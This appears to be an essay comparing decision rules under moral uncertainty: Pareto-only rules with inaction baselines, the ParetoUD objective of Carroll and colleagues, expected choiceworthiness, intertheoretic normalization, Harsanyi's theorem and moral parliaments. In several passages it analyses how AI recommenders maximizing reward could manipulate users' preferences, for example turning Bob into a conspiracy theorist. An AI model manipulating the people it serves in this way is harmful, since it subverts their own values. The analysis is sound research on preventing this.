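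That makes the rule more permissive as the outlook gets worse. If the current plan will decay to −5 but the original alternatives keep their scores, B passes, because its −1 on the second theory is now a gain. If the current plan would instead rise to 5 on both theories without any help, A, B, C and D all fail. Trustees could also abuse the rule by neglecting the current plan, which would lower their baseline and let them adopt plans that the rule would have forbidden to more careful trustees.

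*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) observes that inaction baselines don't always represent safe policies. For someone driving along a motorway, doing nothing means letting go of the wheel. Inaction can also be hard to identify. For a decision about whether to build a superintelligence, it might mean that nobody builds one, or that somebody else does.

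A more basic objection is that an inaction baseline favors omissions. Suppose that doing nothing scores 1 on one theory and −50 on another, while acting scores 0 on both. The rule forbids the agent to act, because acting would lose a point on the first theory. It therefore allows a shortfall of 50 from an omission to avoid a shortfall of 1 from an action. A moral theory that treats doing harm as worse than allowing it already gives killing a lower score than letting die. The inaction baseline counts this distinction a second time, and also applies it to theories that reject it.

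The better defence of inaction is practical. An agent that doesn't know which objective is right may also be bad at predicting the effects of its interference, and other people may have good reasons for the way things already are. The strength of this defence depends on how good the default is and who is looking after it.

### When an AI can change the person it serves

Carroll and colleagues apply an inaction baseline to a harder problem, in which an AI system's actions can change the objectives. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function that scores each step. A *policy* specifies how the system chooses its actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward.

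Their version, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), adds a set Θ of *cognitive states* the person might be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's behaviour, such as preferences, beliefs and moods, and each has its own reward function *R*(θ). The system's actions affect both the next state of the world and the person's next cognitive state. A person in one cognitive state can have views about what the system should do when he is in another, so any step can have several scores.

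For a policy π that runs for *H* steps, let *V*(π, θ) be the expected total reward when *R*(θ) scores every step, whatever state the person is in at that step. A situation is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy has the highest *V*(π, θ) for every θ in Θ. The system then needs a further principle for choosing whose evaluation counts. Carroll and colleagues prove that once someone has chosen such a principle, one can always rewrite the problem as an ordinary decision process whose state records the whole history, but the rewriting doesn't help with choosing the principle.

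Their baseline is an *inaction policy*, π₀, which does nothing at every step. The person's preferences may still drift under π₀. The system *influences* the person only if it changes the probabilities of his future cognitive states from what they would have been under that drift. In this notation, a policy π is unambiguously desirable when

*V*(π, θ) ≥ *V*(π₀, θ) for every θ in Θ.

If several of these policies are Pareto-efficient, ParetoUD picks one arbitrarily. Carroll and colleagues took the idea of unambiguous desirability from "individual rationality" in game theory, the condition that nobody in a deal would do better by walking away from it.

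In the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, exposure makes him a believer at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The rewards for each step are:

| Who evaluates the step | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---:|---:|
| Bob in his natural state | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over ten steps, natural Bob's reward function gives 100 for never showing the content and −1,000 for always showing it. The conspiracy theorist's gives −1,000 for never showing it and 1,000 for always showing it. The two reward functions have different best policies, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

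Suppose the system adds up Bob's rewards, scoring each step by what he values at that step. If it always shows him conspiracy theories, the first step scores -100 and each of the other nine scores 100, for a total of 800. Doing nothing totals 100. The system gets a higher total by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever there are at least three steps. Over two steps, influencing him totals 0 and doing nothing totals 20, while over three steps the totals are 100 and 30.

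ParetoUD allows only inaction here. If the system shows the content on *k* of the *H* steps, natural Bob's reward function gives a total of 10*H* − 110*k*, compared with 10*H* for inaction. Any *k* above zero is a loss, and so is any lottery that might show him the content. The conspiracy theorist's gain of 200*k* can't compensate for that loss.

This protects Bob only because the baseline is a system that leaves him alone. Suppose the baseline were instead a platform that already showed him conspiracy theories at every step. The conspiracy theorist would lose 200 for each step without them, so the only unambiguously desirable policy would be to keep showing them. The AI system would then be in the same position as the diner in the meat case.

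Carroll and colleagues define their baseline as the status quo without the system, which can be hard to identify in practice. In another of their examples, a recommender can serve either ordinary news or clickbait, which users enjoy more at first but which leaves them disillusioned. Carroll and colleagues treat news as the default because a recommender based on users' votes would probably serve it, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, ParetoUD would keep it, since users who are not yet disillusioned prefer it.

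A much more benign case has exactly the same rewards as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want nudges, but once energized, she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Someone might reasonably think that the trainer should nudge Diana and the recommender should leave Bob alone. No objective that depends only on the mathematical structure can produce both results, and ParetoUD leaves both people alone.

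### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare ParetoUD with seven other objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts. Besides Bob, Diana and the clickbait recommender, they consider Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life if the AI motivated him to take it up. They also consider Charlie, who aims to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can raise his target to three or four by making him anxious about dehydration. The table gives the optimal behaviour for people who start in the states just described.

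| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | Clickbait | Diana | Charlie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each moment | Influence | Nothing | News until the last step, then clickbait | Nudge | Nothing |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | News | Nudge | Nothing |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Nothing | Influence | Clickbait | Nothing | Raise target to 3 |
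| Natural shifts reward | The selves that would arise without the AI | Nothing | Influence | Clickbait | Nothing | Raise target to 3 |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each moment, with all influence ruled out | Nothing | Nothing | News | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | The present self, one step ahead | Nothing | Influence | Clickbait until the user is disillusioned | Nothing | Raise target to 4 |
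| Privileged reward | One self chosen in advance | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable self | Nothing | Nothing | News | Nothing | Raise target to 3 |

Carroll and colleagues also judged whether each policy was desirable, undesirable or hard to assess, though they warned that readers might disagree. Only ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward never produced a policy they judged undesirable. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the cases of Bob, Derek and the recommender are all warnings about influence, and a system that keeps to the default does well in all of them. If news counts as the default, ParetoUD departs from the default only for Charlie. Carroll and colleagues call this conservatism its main drawback. They suggest that if a system can do nothing unambiguously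 good, its designers should ask whether to build it.

ParetoUD does allow influence when all the selves agree. In another example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Each possible future Taylor would prefer the career they ended up in, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying stuck is worst. ParetoUD lets the AI encourage either career and rules out leaving Taylor stuck, but it gives no reason to prefer one career to the other.

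Checking for agreement can also catch errors that have nothing to do with caution. Suppose a person's initial reward function gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence, and the one he would have after being influenced gives 25 to inaction and 20 to influence. Inaction scores higher under both functions at every step. But a system that maximizes real-time reward over three steps will influence him twice and then stop, for a total of 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for doing nothing. The total is higher because influence moves him to a reward function with larger numbers, even though the policy scores worse than inaction under both functions.

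Charlie's case shows a gap in ParetoUD. With a target of three he drinks two units a day, which his original reward function scores at 0, up from −1. But the anxious Charlie scores the same two units at −5, partly because worrying is unpleasant. The test misses this harm because it compares each reward function's score for a policy only with its score for inaction. The anxious Charlie's function includes the worry in both scores, so it cancels out. Carroll and colleagues judge the result hard to assess. They also acknowledge that their reward functions can't directly express preferences about which preferences to have, which would include a wish not to become anxious.

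### Selves that only the AI could create

A cognitive state is *reachable* if at least one policy gives it a probability above zero at some step. Carroll and colleagues assume that every state in Θ is reachable, so ParetoUD gives a veto to every self that the AI could bring about, even if it never does. This seems defensible in Derek's case, because although the unhappy poet would exist only if the AI encouraged Derek, that poet would then have to live with the result.

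The veto is harder to defend when it belongs to somebody who would exist only under a different policy. Suppose the system could also send Bob a science bulletin, which would leave him in his natural state. Natural Bob gives the bulletin 20, which is 10 more than he gives inaction. The conspiracy theorist gives it −101, which is 1 less than he gives inaction. ParetoUD forbids the bulletin because of the conspiracy theorist's objection, even though sending it would not turn Bob into him. If engineers removed the system's ability to show conspiracy theories, Bob could no longer become the conspiracy theorist, so the veto would disappear and the system could send the bulletin.

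Conversely, a more persuasive system could create more selves, each with a veto. If it could produce someone who rated every other policy below inaction, it would have to do nothing. This makes the rule a poor test of whether a particular act is good for Bob, though it might be a welcome reason to build less manipulative systems.

Thaler and Sunstein proposed a less demanding test for nudging, the practice of steering people's choices by changing how the options are presented. They held that a nudge is legitimate if the people nudged would judge themselves better off afterwards. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, considers someone who would rather stay childless but who would be glad of the decision after adopting a child. A government nudge towards adoption would pass the test, but only because it had changed his values. The obvious fix is to ask him both before and after.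 Carroll and colleagues describe unambiguous desirability as a generalization of a before-and-after test. Besides a person's judgments before and after the nudge, it takes into account the judgments that person might have made after anything else the nudger could have done.

Pettigrew thinks the repaired test still has a problem. He draws instead on an account in which the utility a person uses to make a choice is a weighted average of the utilities of their different selves. A large gain for one self can then outweigh a small loss for another, but somebody has to choose the weights and put the selves' utilities on a common scale.

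ParetoUD could instead limit the veto to selves who would exist under either the proposed policy or inaction. That would allow Bob's science bulletin and still forbid the conspiracy theories, because natural Bob exists at the start. But a system could then avoid a veto by never creating the selves who would object. For example, a tutor might be able to either teach a student or flatter him. The student he would become if taught might rate flattery below no tutoring at all, but he exists under neither flattery nor inaction, so the narrower veto would leave nobody to object to the flattery.

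### Later work

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) cites Carroll and colleagues on how AI systems might change individual preferences. It adds that a population with less diverse preferences might be easier to satisfy, which gives a system an incentive to manipulate people. The incentive would be especially strong under a Pareto-only rule that counted only people's current preferences, since converting a dissenter would remove a veto. This is another reason to count all reachable preferences from the start, because converting someone would then not remove any preference from consideration.

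*Constructive Alignment* accepts the model of changing rewards but rejects ParetoUD, on the grounds that inaction always counts as desirable and ParetoUD would often recommend it. Inaction always passes the test because it is compared with itself, not because it leaves the person's reward unchanged, as the paper claims. Preferences can drift under inaction too. Taylor's case also shows that ParetoUD won't necessarily choose inaction just because it passes. But Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the same practical problem with their own proposal.

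The paper instead proposes maximizing an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to limits on how the system may change the person. One limit is on conflict between layers of preference, such as short-term wants and long-term values. If *D*ₜ measures that conflict at step *t*, the system must keep the sum Σ γᵗ*D*ₜ below a fixed tolerance, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can give later conflict less weight. Another limit is on how dissatisfied the person would be with the whole course of events if he judged it by his final preferences.

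The limit on final dissatisfaction would not protect Bob, because by the end he is a conspiracy theorist who approves of what happened to him. Protecting him would take a separate limit on manipulation, which the paper also calls for. Setting the tolerances above zero allows the system to act in more cases than ParetoUD does, but whoever sets them has to decide how much conflict or regret is acceptable in exchange for a gain in well-being. ParetoUD requires no such judgement, but it often recommends that the system do nothing.

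## Comparison with maximizing expected choiceworthiness

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) treats uncertainty between moral theories in the same way that standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts. If an agent has credence *p*ᵢ in theory *i*, the expected choiceworthiness of an option *x* is

EC(*x*) = Σ *p*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*),

and the agent should choose the option with the highest total. The foundation has credence one half in each of its two theories, so B scores ½ × 10 + ½ × (−1) = 4.5. D scores 3, A and C score 2.5 each, and the current plan scores 0. MEC therefore selects B, the only alternative that the Pareto-only rule forbids.

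MacAskill and colleagues defend MEC by arguing that moral uncertainty should be treated like factual uncertainty. In one of their examples, Sophie is sure that eating a chicken would be wrong if chickens were persons, but she is unsure whether they are. She also can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If factual and moral uncertainty required different decision rules, she might need to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before deciding whether to eat the chicken, which MacAskill and colleagues find bizarre. The same rule applies even though moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The thousandth digit of π could not have been otherwise either, but someone who hasn't calculated it should still pay about ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7.

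MEC also allows an agent to hedge. Susan, another of their characters, must decide how to use a medicine and is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Two of her options are each right on one view and extremely wrong on the other, while a third is slightly wrong on both. The third option maximizes expected choiceworthiness, and most people would probably recommend it too. The Pareto-only rule would not let her switch to it from either of the others, because the switch would be slightly worse on one view, even though it would remove the risk of doing something extremely wrong.

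### Finding a common scale

B wins under MEC only as long as the second theory's points don't count for too much against the first's. Suppose the foundation multiplies all the second theory's scores by five. A then scores 1 and 20, for an expected choiceworthiness of 10.5, followed by D with 9, C with 4.5 and B with 2.5. The second theory still ranks every plan and every lottery the same way, so this is only a change of units, like switching from metres to feet. But it moves B from first place to last among the four alternatives, while every Pareto verdict stays the same.

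MEC therefore needs an *intertheoretic comparison*, a judgement of how much a gain on one theory is worth in units of another. Let *k* be the number of points on the first theory that one point on the second is worth. B has the highest expected choiceworthiness when *k* is below 1.75, D when it is between 1.75 and 2, and A when it is above 2, but C never does.

The theories do not determine *k*, because each theory's unit is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) note in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that the same problem arises when comparing people's preferences. Alice's and Bob's preferences don't determine whether the difference between coffee and tea matters twice as much to her as the difference between beer and vodka matters to him.

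A natural repair is to find something both theories value and set the scales so that they agree about it. MacAskill and colleagues show how this can go wrong with utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off. Suppose utilitarianism scores a life by its length in years, while prioritarianism scores it by the square root of its length. At any given age, both theories agree that saving two people is twice as good as saving one. Giving nine more years to a 16-year-old is worth 9 on the first theory and √25 − √16 = 1 on the second, which suggests an exchange rate of 9 to 1. Giving nine more years to a 64-year-old is worth 9 on the first theory but about 0.54 on the second, which suggests a rate of about 16.5 to 1. The exchange rate therefore depends on which age is used to set the scales.

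Some pairs of theories have nothing in common on which to base a comparison. Carr (2021), in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives the example of one theory on which only happiness has value and another on which only the cultivation of virtue does. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, proposes that the theories' content, including the deeper claims that explain their scores, should determine how to compare them. This is promising where the theories share a source of value, but seems much less so for Carr's pair.

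MacAskill and colleagues suggest that choiceworthiness might be an absolute quantity, like mass. Doubling every score in a theory would then produce a different theory, on which everything mattered twice as much, and the agent would divide her credence among the many versions. Suppose that someone who used to favour her family comes to think that everybody counts equally. She might now care about strangers as much as she used to care about her family, or about her family only as much as she used to care about strangers. MacAskill and colleagues think that her reasons for changing her mind indicate which version deserves more credence. Comparisons between theories are therefore meaningful on this view, but the agent still has to work out how the theories compare.

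Carr earlier proposed avoiding theories and spreading credence over hypotheses about how choiceworthy each option really is. Aboodi objects in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* (2022) that the agent must still justify her comparisons of value, whether or not she calls the hypotheses "theories".

### Giving each theory an equal say

Another group of repairs uses only the pattern of the theories' scores, not their content. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the gap between the best and worst available options as equal on every theory. The foundation's plans span 10 points on the first theory and 5 on the second, so *k* is 2 and A and D tie.

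Lockhart wanted to avoid favouring any theory, but MacAskill and colleagues show that his method, which gives every theory the same range of choiceworthiness, favours theories that sort options into two classes. They equalise the ranges across all possible decisions and consider an agent with credence 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism whose worst outcome is 10 billion people living in agony, and 0.01 in an absolutist theory on which all wrong acts are about equally bad. Equal ranges make a single lie as bad on the absolutist theory as those 10 billion lives are on the utilitarian one. The agent must then refuse to lie to a murderer to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is far below 0.01.

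They prefer to equalize the *variance*, the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. Part of their argument is geometrical. A theory that gives every option the same score has no influence on the decision, and one can measure another theory's influence by how far its list of scores is from the nearest uniform list. That distance is proportional to the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with equal variance have equal influence.

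The scores of the foundation's five plans have a variance of 12.24 on the first theory and 3.44 on the second. The ratio of the standard deviations is √(12.24/3.44) ≈ 1.89, so D ranks first. If the foundation could start plan B in either spring or autumn and listed these as two plans with identical scores, the ratio would rise to about 2.08, and A would rank first.

| How the foundation compares the theories | Value of *k* | Plan chosen by MEC | Expected choiceworthiness in first-theory points |
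|---|---:|---|---:|
| Scores at face value | 1 | B | 4.5 |
| Equal variance | 1.89 | D | 4.33 |
| Equal range | 2 | A or D | 4.5 |
| Equal variance, with B listed twice | 2.08 | A | 4.66 |
| Second theory's scores multiplied by five | 5 | A | 10.5 |

MacAskill and colleagues deal with duplicated options by giving each option a size, or "measure", so that the spring and autumn versions of B share the size that B had before. This works, but someone has to decide how large each option is and which options count. If only the available options count, the exchange rate can change whenever an option appears or disappears, and no decision can be more important to a theory than any other decision. If all conceivable options count, the rate stays fixed but nobody can calculate it. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer to count only the available options.

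*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post by a collaborator on this research, says that the search for a principled method failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that any normalization that reaches Pareto-efficient results must either depend on irrelevant alternatives or let one theory dictate every choice. The Pareto-only rule does not depend on irrelevant alternatives as long as its baseline is fixed, because whether it allows a change depends only on the scores of the change and the baseline.

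The rule's other advantage is that it can use theories that only rank options, for which expected choiceworthiness is undefined. For those theories, MacAskill and colleagues recommend a version of the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. If the foundation used only the rankings, A, C and D would tie with an average score of 1, while B would score 0. These scores don't reflect how far ahead B is on the first theory.

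But this advantage may matter less than it seems, because Carr doubts that any credible theory only ranks options. Such a theory could rank giving $4,999 to a malaria charity below giving $5,000, and bombing a school below both, but it could not imply that the bombing is much worse. She finds this absurd, and thinks it more plausible that many theories specify some gaps between options only roughly. She represents such theories by sets of score functions.

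### Harsanyi's theorem

All these difficulties might tempt an agent to stop weighing theories against each other, but a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 shows what that would cost. Harsanyi wrote about people's welfare, and Hänni and Popper apply his result to moral theories. It relies on the four standard axioms of expected utility theory:

- *Completeness*: of any two options, the agent ranks at least one as high as the other.
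- *Transitivity*: rankings carry over along a chain of options.
- *Independence*: combining two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change how they rank.
- *Continuity*: small enough changes in probability don't reverse a strict preference.

Suppose that the agent and every theory satisfy these axioms, so that each ranks lotteries by their expected scores. Suppose also that the agent respects unanimity, which means that whenever every theory ranks one lottery at least as high as another, she does too. If *U* is the function whose expected value she maximizes, then

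*U*(*x*) = *c*₀ + Σ *c*ᵢ*u*ᵢ(*x*),

where none of the weights *c*ᵢ is negative. In other words, she must act as if she were maximizing a weighted sum of the theories' scores.

The proof first shows that *U* depends only on the options' scores, since unanimity requires the agent to rank two options equally if they have the same scores on every theory. A lottery's score on each theory is the probability-weighted average of its options' scores, and its value to the agent is the same weighted average of their values of *U*. A function that preserves averages in this way must be a weighted sum of the scores plus a constant, and unanimity ensures that the weights can be chosen so that none is negative.

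The theorem is an argument for having some exchange rate between theories, but it doesn't determine what the weights should be. MEC uses the agent's credences *p*ᵢ as weights. Hänni and Popper point out that an agent who always follows her favourite theory also satisfies the theorem, by giving that theory a weight of 1 and all the others 0. And if the agent gives every theory some credence, one can redescribe any set of weights *c*ᵢ as MEC by replacing each *u*ᵢ with (*c*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)*u*ᵢ.

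Maximizing expected choiceworthiness does require the agent to use the same weights in all her choices, and the Pareto-only rule violates this requirement. If *w* is again the first theory's weight, B's weighted score is 11*w* − 1 and D's is always 3. Refusing to replace the current plan with B therefore makes sense only if *w* is at most 1/11, while refusing to replace B with D makes sense only if *w* is at least 4/11. The rule requires the first refusal when the foundation starts with the current plan and the second when it starts with B, so no single set of weights is consistent with both.

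### May an agent leave options unranked?

The Pareto-only rule gives up one axiom, completeness. It relies on the unanimity order, which is transitive and satisfies continuity. The order also satisfies independence, because combining two options with the same chance of a third shrinks the gap between them on every theory and never reverses it. However, the order leaves A and D unranked, and when options are unranked, the rule requires the agent to stay where she is.

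Completeness is probably the easiest of the four axioms to give up. Someone who violates transitivity makes judgements that conflict with one another, whereas someone who doesn't rank A against D has made no judgement about how they compare. If no fact determines how many points on one theory a point on the other is worth, it is hard to see why rationality should require her to make up a number.

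The usual objection to an incomplete ranking is that the agent has to choose anyway. Danan points out that completeness allows a ranking to guide every decision, while independence keeps its guidance coherent. He suggests that a society might use a coherent but incomplete ranking first, and turn to a complete but less coherent one only where the first doesn't settle the matter. So the need to act shows that the agent needs a further rule, but not that the first ranking was defective.

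Harsanyi assumed that every individual's ranking was complete. Danan also proves that if individuals may leave options unranked, no non-trivial method of combining their preferences can satisfy completeness, independence and unanimity about ties while ranking any two options solely by how individuals evaluate those two. If the same is true of moral theories, an agent who takes incomplete theories seriously may have to give up completeness or another condition at least as attractive.

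This doesn't mean she has to keep her starting point. Carr describes two rules that are more permissive. The first, from the philosopher Isaac Levi, allows any option that ranks first on at least one admissible way of scoring the options. If the foundation admits all weights, this rule allows A, B and D. The second, from the economist Amartya Sen, allows an option if, for each alternative, some admissible scoring ranks the option at least as high as that alternative. Sen's rule also allows C, which ties with or beats A when *w* is at least 1/2, D when it is at least 2/3, and B when it is at most 1/4. No single value of *w* ranks C first, so the rule allows C only because it permits different weights for comparisons with different alternatives.

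Levi's rule can permit sequences of choices that are certain to turn out worse than some available alternative. Carr mentions a stricter version that avoids this by requiring every choice in a sequence to be best on the same scoring. The foundation could follow this version by picking any *w* and keeping it, although the choice of *w* would be arbitrary.

A more awkward problem for someone who hopes to avoid weights entirely is that, if lotteries are available, every Pareto-efficient option maximizes some weighted sum, as Hänni and Popper explain. A foundation that stays with A acts as if *w* were at most 1/3, and one that stays with B acts as if it were at least 4/11. Each foundation's starting point has in effect determined how it weighs the theories, though neither foundation has decided how to compare them.

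An agent may therefore reasonably leave A and D unranked, but leaving B and the current plan unranked means taking seriously an exchange rate of ten to one. That rate will sometimes be a real possibility, but an agent who lacks a precise exchange rate can still know enough to rule it out.

### Fanaticism and the veto

MEC and the Pareto-only rule can both let a very improbable theory determine a decision. Under MEC, this happens when the stakes according to that theory are large enough, and it is known as *fanaticism*.

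MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms somebody. He has credence 0.99 in utilitarianism, on which lying scores 9.99 and staying silent scores 0. His remaining 0.01 is in an absolutist theory that forbids lying whatever the consequences. If lying scores minus infinity on that theory, its expected choiceworthiness is also minus infinity, even if Doug's credence in the theory is only one in a billion. But Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which letting ten people die is infinitely wrong. Almost any option might be infinitely right or wrong on some theory, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness may be unable to recommend anything.

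MacAskill and colleagues reply that the same problem arises with uncertainty about facts, since there is some chance that going to church leads to an infinitely good afterlife. They expect the same solution to work in both cases, though they admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory one. They also question the comparison between the two theories, which assumes that both agree about the value of saving a life. Doug could instead assume that both agree about the wrongness of a lie. Saving a life would then have almost no value on the absolutist theory, and utilitarianism would have the higher stakes. If he divides his credence between the two comparisons, lying may well maximize expected choiceworthiness.

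The Pareto-only rule has a corresponding problem that doesn't depend on the stakes. Suppose the foundation becomes 99 per cent confident in the first theory. B's expected choiceworthiness at face value is now 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 1 = 9.89. MEC would rank B below the current plan only if B's score on the second theory were below −990, whereas the Pareto-only rule would forbid B even if that score were −0.001.

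However, MEC can require drastic action on the basis of an improbable theory, whereas the Pareto-only rule can forbid a change on the basis of one. Suppose a new plan scored −5 on the first theory and 10,000 on the second. Its expected choiceworthiness would be −4.95 + 100 = 95.05, so MEC would require the foundation to adopt a plan that it was 99 per cent sure was harmful. The Pareto-only rule would forbid the plan.

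A defender of the rule can add that small objections are often easy to meet. If the foundation could combine B with a minor grant that added one point on the second theory and subtracted nothing on the first, the package would pass. Without such a grant, the foundation might have to give up B's 10 points. An agent could also refuse to give very improbable theories a veto, but she would need a threshold, and a tiny change in credence could then take a theory from having no influence to having a veto. Under MEC, a theory's influence falls smoothly as the agent's credence in it falls.

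When scores are finite, variance normalization gives some protection against fanaticism. With five plans of equal size, the best and worst scores on a theory can be at most √10 ≈ 3.2 standard deviations apart. A theory with credence 0.01 can therefore shift the comparison between two plans by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. Unfortunately, the same limit applies when the theory is right that the stakes are enormous.

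MEC can also have a veto problem. MacAskill and colleagues consider an agent who must choose between saving a hundred lives and preventing one other person's headache. She has credence 0.9999 in utilitarianism and 0.0001 in a theory on which one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody. That theory can't rank the two options, because each helps different people.

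One way to extend MEC to such a theory is to consider every way of filling in its missing comparisons and require them all to agree. But some of these would give preventing the headache a trillion points and saving the hundred lives one point. That difference would outweigh the utilitarian's million points for saving the lives, so MEC could not rank saving the lives above preventing the headache. A credence of one in ten thousand in what is essentially a Pareto-only theory would make MEC almost as indecisive as the Pareto-only rule.

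MacAskill and colleagues respond by equalizing the variance of the two theories, after which saving the lives wins however one fills in the missing comparisons. This seems to be the right answer, but MEC gives a verdict here only because of a normalization that has its own problems with duplicated options and changing menus.

### Admitting a range of weights

Since the foundation probably knows something about the exchange rate but not its exact value, it could consider only a limited range of weights, as in Danan's rankings. It would make a change only if the change scored at least as high as the baseline under every weight in the range and higher under at least one.

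Suppose the foundation is confident that *w*, the first theory's weight, lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With equal credences, this means that a point on the second theory is worth somewhere between two thirds of a point and one and a half points on the first. The five plans then have the following weighted scores:

| Plan | Weighted score | At *w* = 0.4 | At *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
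| A | 4 − 3*w* | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| B | 11*w* − 1 | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| C | 1 + 3*w* | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

B beats every other plan at both ends of the range and therefore everywhere in between. The foundation may move to B from any other plan, including A, although the Pareto-only rule forbids the move from A to B. It can never leave B, and if it keeps moving whenever it is allowed to, it must eventually arrive there. Every pair of plans except A and C now has a ranking, which makes nine of the ten pairs, compared with three under the unanimity order.

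Sen proposed this idea for comparisons of people's welfare in 1970, under the name *partial comparability*. He pointed out that one can judge that the burning of Rome reduced the Romans' total welfare, even though Nero enjoyed it, without measuring his pleasure precisely against other people's suffering. One only has to rule out exchange rates on which his pleasure outweighs everyone else's losses combined. A Pareto-only rule could not recommend putting out the fire, because Nero would be worse off. With no comparability, Sen's method also ranks two options only when everybody agrees on their order. As the range of admissible rates narrows, it ranks more pairs and never reverses an earlier ranking.

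MacAskill and colleagues themselves use a rough range of this kind when they discuss Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They estimate that $3,200 would save a child's life. Most people would think it wrong to keep $3,200 rather than save a drowning child, and MacAskill and colleagues think this holds even if the rescue had only a one-in-ten chance of succeeding. They are much less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. They infer that giving the money, if Singer is right, matters at least ten times as much as keeping it does if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as much.

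On those figures, someone with a credence of 0.1 in Singer's conclusion should give, and someone with a credence of 0.005 may keep the money. At 0.05, the answer depends on where in the range the true rate lies. A rule that required a change to be better at every rate in the range would let someone at 0.05 keep doing what she was already doing, so the baseline would matter only in these intermediate cases.

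A range of exchange rates also weakens the veto of improbable theories, because each weight reflects both a credence and a rate. If the foundation had credence 0.99 in the first theory, the second could block the move from the current plan to B only if the foundation admitted rates above 990 to 1. An upper limit on the rate also protects against fanaticism, because it limits how much an improbable theory can influence the choice.

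The main drawback is that somebody has to set the limits, and small differences in them can change which moves are allowed. If the foundation admitted weights between 0.35 and 0.65, B would score 2.85 at a weight of 0.35, below both A and D. The foundation could then no longer move from A or D to B. If it started at A, it could move to D but no further.

If the foundation averaged over the range, as a supporter of MEC might suggest, the result could depend on the units. Suppose a point on the second theory is equally likely to be worth one fifth of a point on the first or five points. Its average value is 2.6 points on the first theory, and A has the higher expected choiceworthiness. But a point on the first theory is then equally likely to be worth five points on the second or one fifth of a point. Its average value is also 2.6 points, this time on the second theory, and B has the higher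 expected choiceworthiness. An absolute scale of choiceworthiness would avoid this by providing a unit that belonged to neither theory. Without one, the foundation has no obvious reason to prefer either average, and requiring agreement across the range is a sensible alternative.

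## Comparison with moral parliaments and bargaining

The Pareto-only rule does not help the foundation choose among A, C and D, and MEC requires an exchange rate between the theories. In 2009 Bostrom proposed a moral parliament, which is meant to avoid the need for an exchange rate by leaving the decision to the theories' delegates.

Under ordinary majority voting, a theory with credence 0.51 would win every time. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that votes only set probabilities, so that an option with 10 per cent of the votes has a 10 per cent chance of winning. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Suppose someone has credence 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The utilitarian delegates can offer to vote with the egoists on most matters in return for support on the few matters the utilitarians think most important. The egoists gain from this because they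 believe they would otherwise have only a 90 per cent chance of winning each vote. Bostrom expects such a person to give some of her income to research on threats to humanity's survival and otherwise to live selfishly.

### Voting as if by lottery

Newberry and Ord turn this idea into a more definite procedure. Delegates first negotiate on each motion, and may trade votes, propose new options or agree to back a compromise. Each then casts one vote. Since every vote seems to change the options' chances of winning, even a large majority has a reason to offer a small minority something for its support.

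Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who must choose between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She has credence 0.4 in a theory on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie, and 0.3 in one that also counts vertebrates, which favours the linguine. She has credence 0.1 in a theory that counts all animals, which favours the curry, and 0.2 in one that forbids only pork. If she followed her most probable theory, she would eat the pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would eat the linguine. Newberry and Ord expect the moral parliament to choose the curry, because most delegates strongly object to the pie, some strongly object to the linguine, and none strongly objects to the curry. The example includes no scores, so their prediction is a judgement.

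Using the foundation's scores, suppose each theory has 50 of 100 delegates. Without a deal, 50 vote for B and 50 for A, which gives the random dictator's expected scores of 5.5 and 1.5. The first theory's delegates would refuse a deal in which everyone votes for D, which scores only 3 on their theory. But both sides gain if 36 delegates vote for B and 64 for D, because the expected scores are then 5.52 and 1.56. The parliament then chooses the option with the most votes, so D wins and the first theory's delegates get 3 instead of the 5.52 they expected. Deciding by plurality keeps the agent from acting at random, but it means a deal may leave one side worse off than no deal.

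The parliament doesn't protect the current plan either. With 99 delegates for the first theory and one for the second, B would win, although it is worse than the current plan on the second theory.

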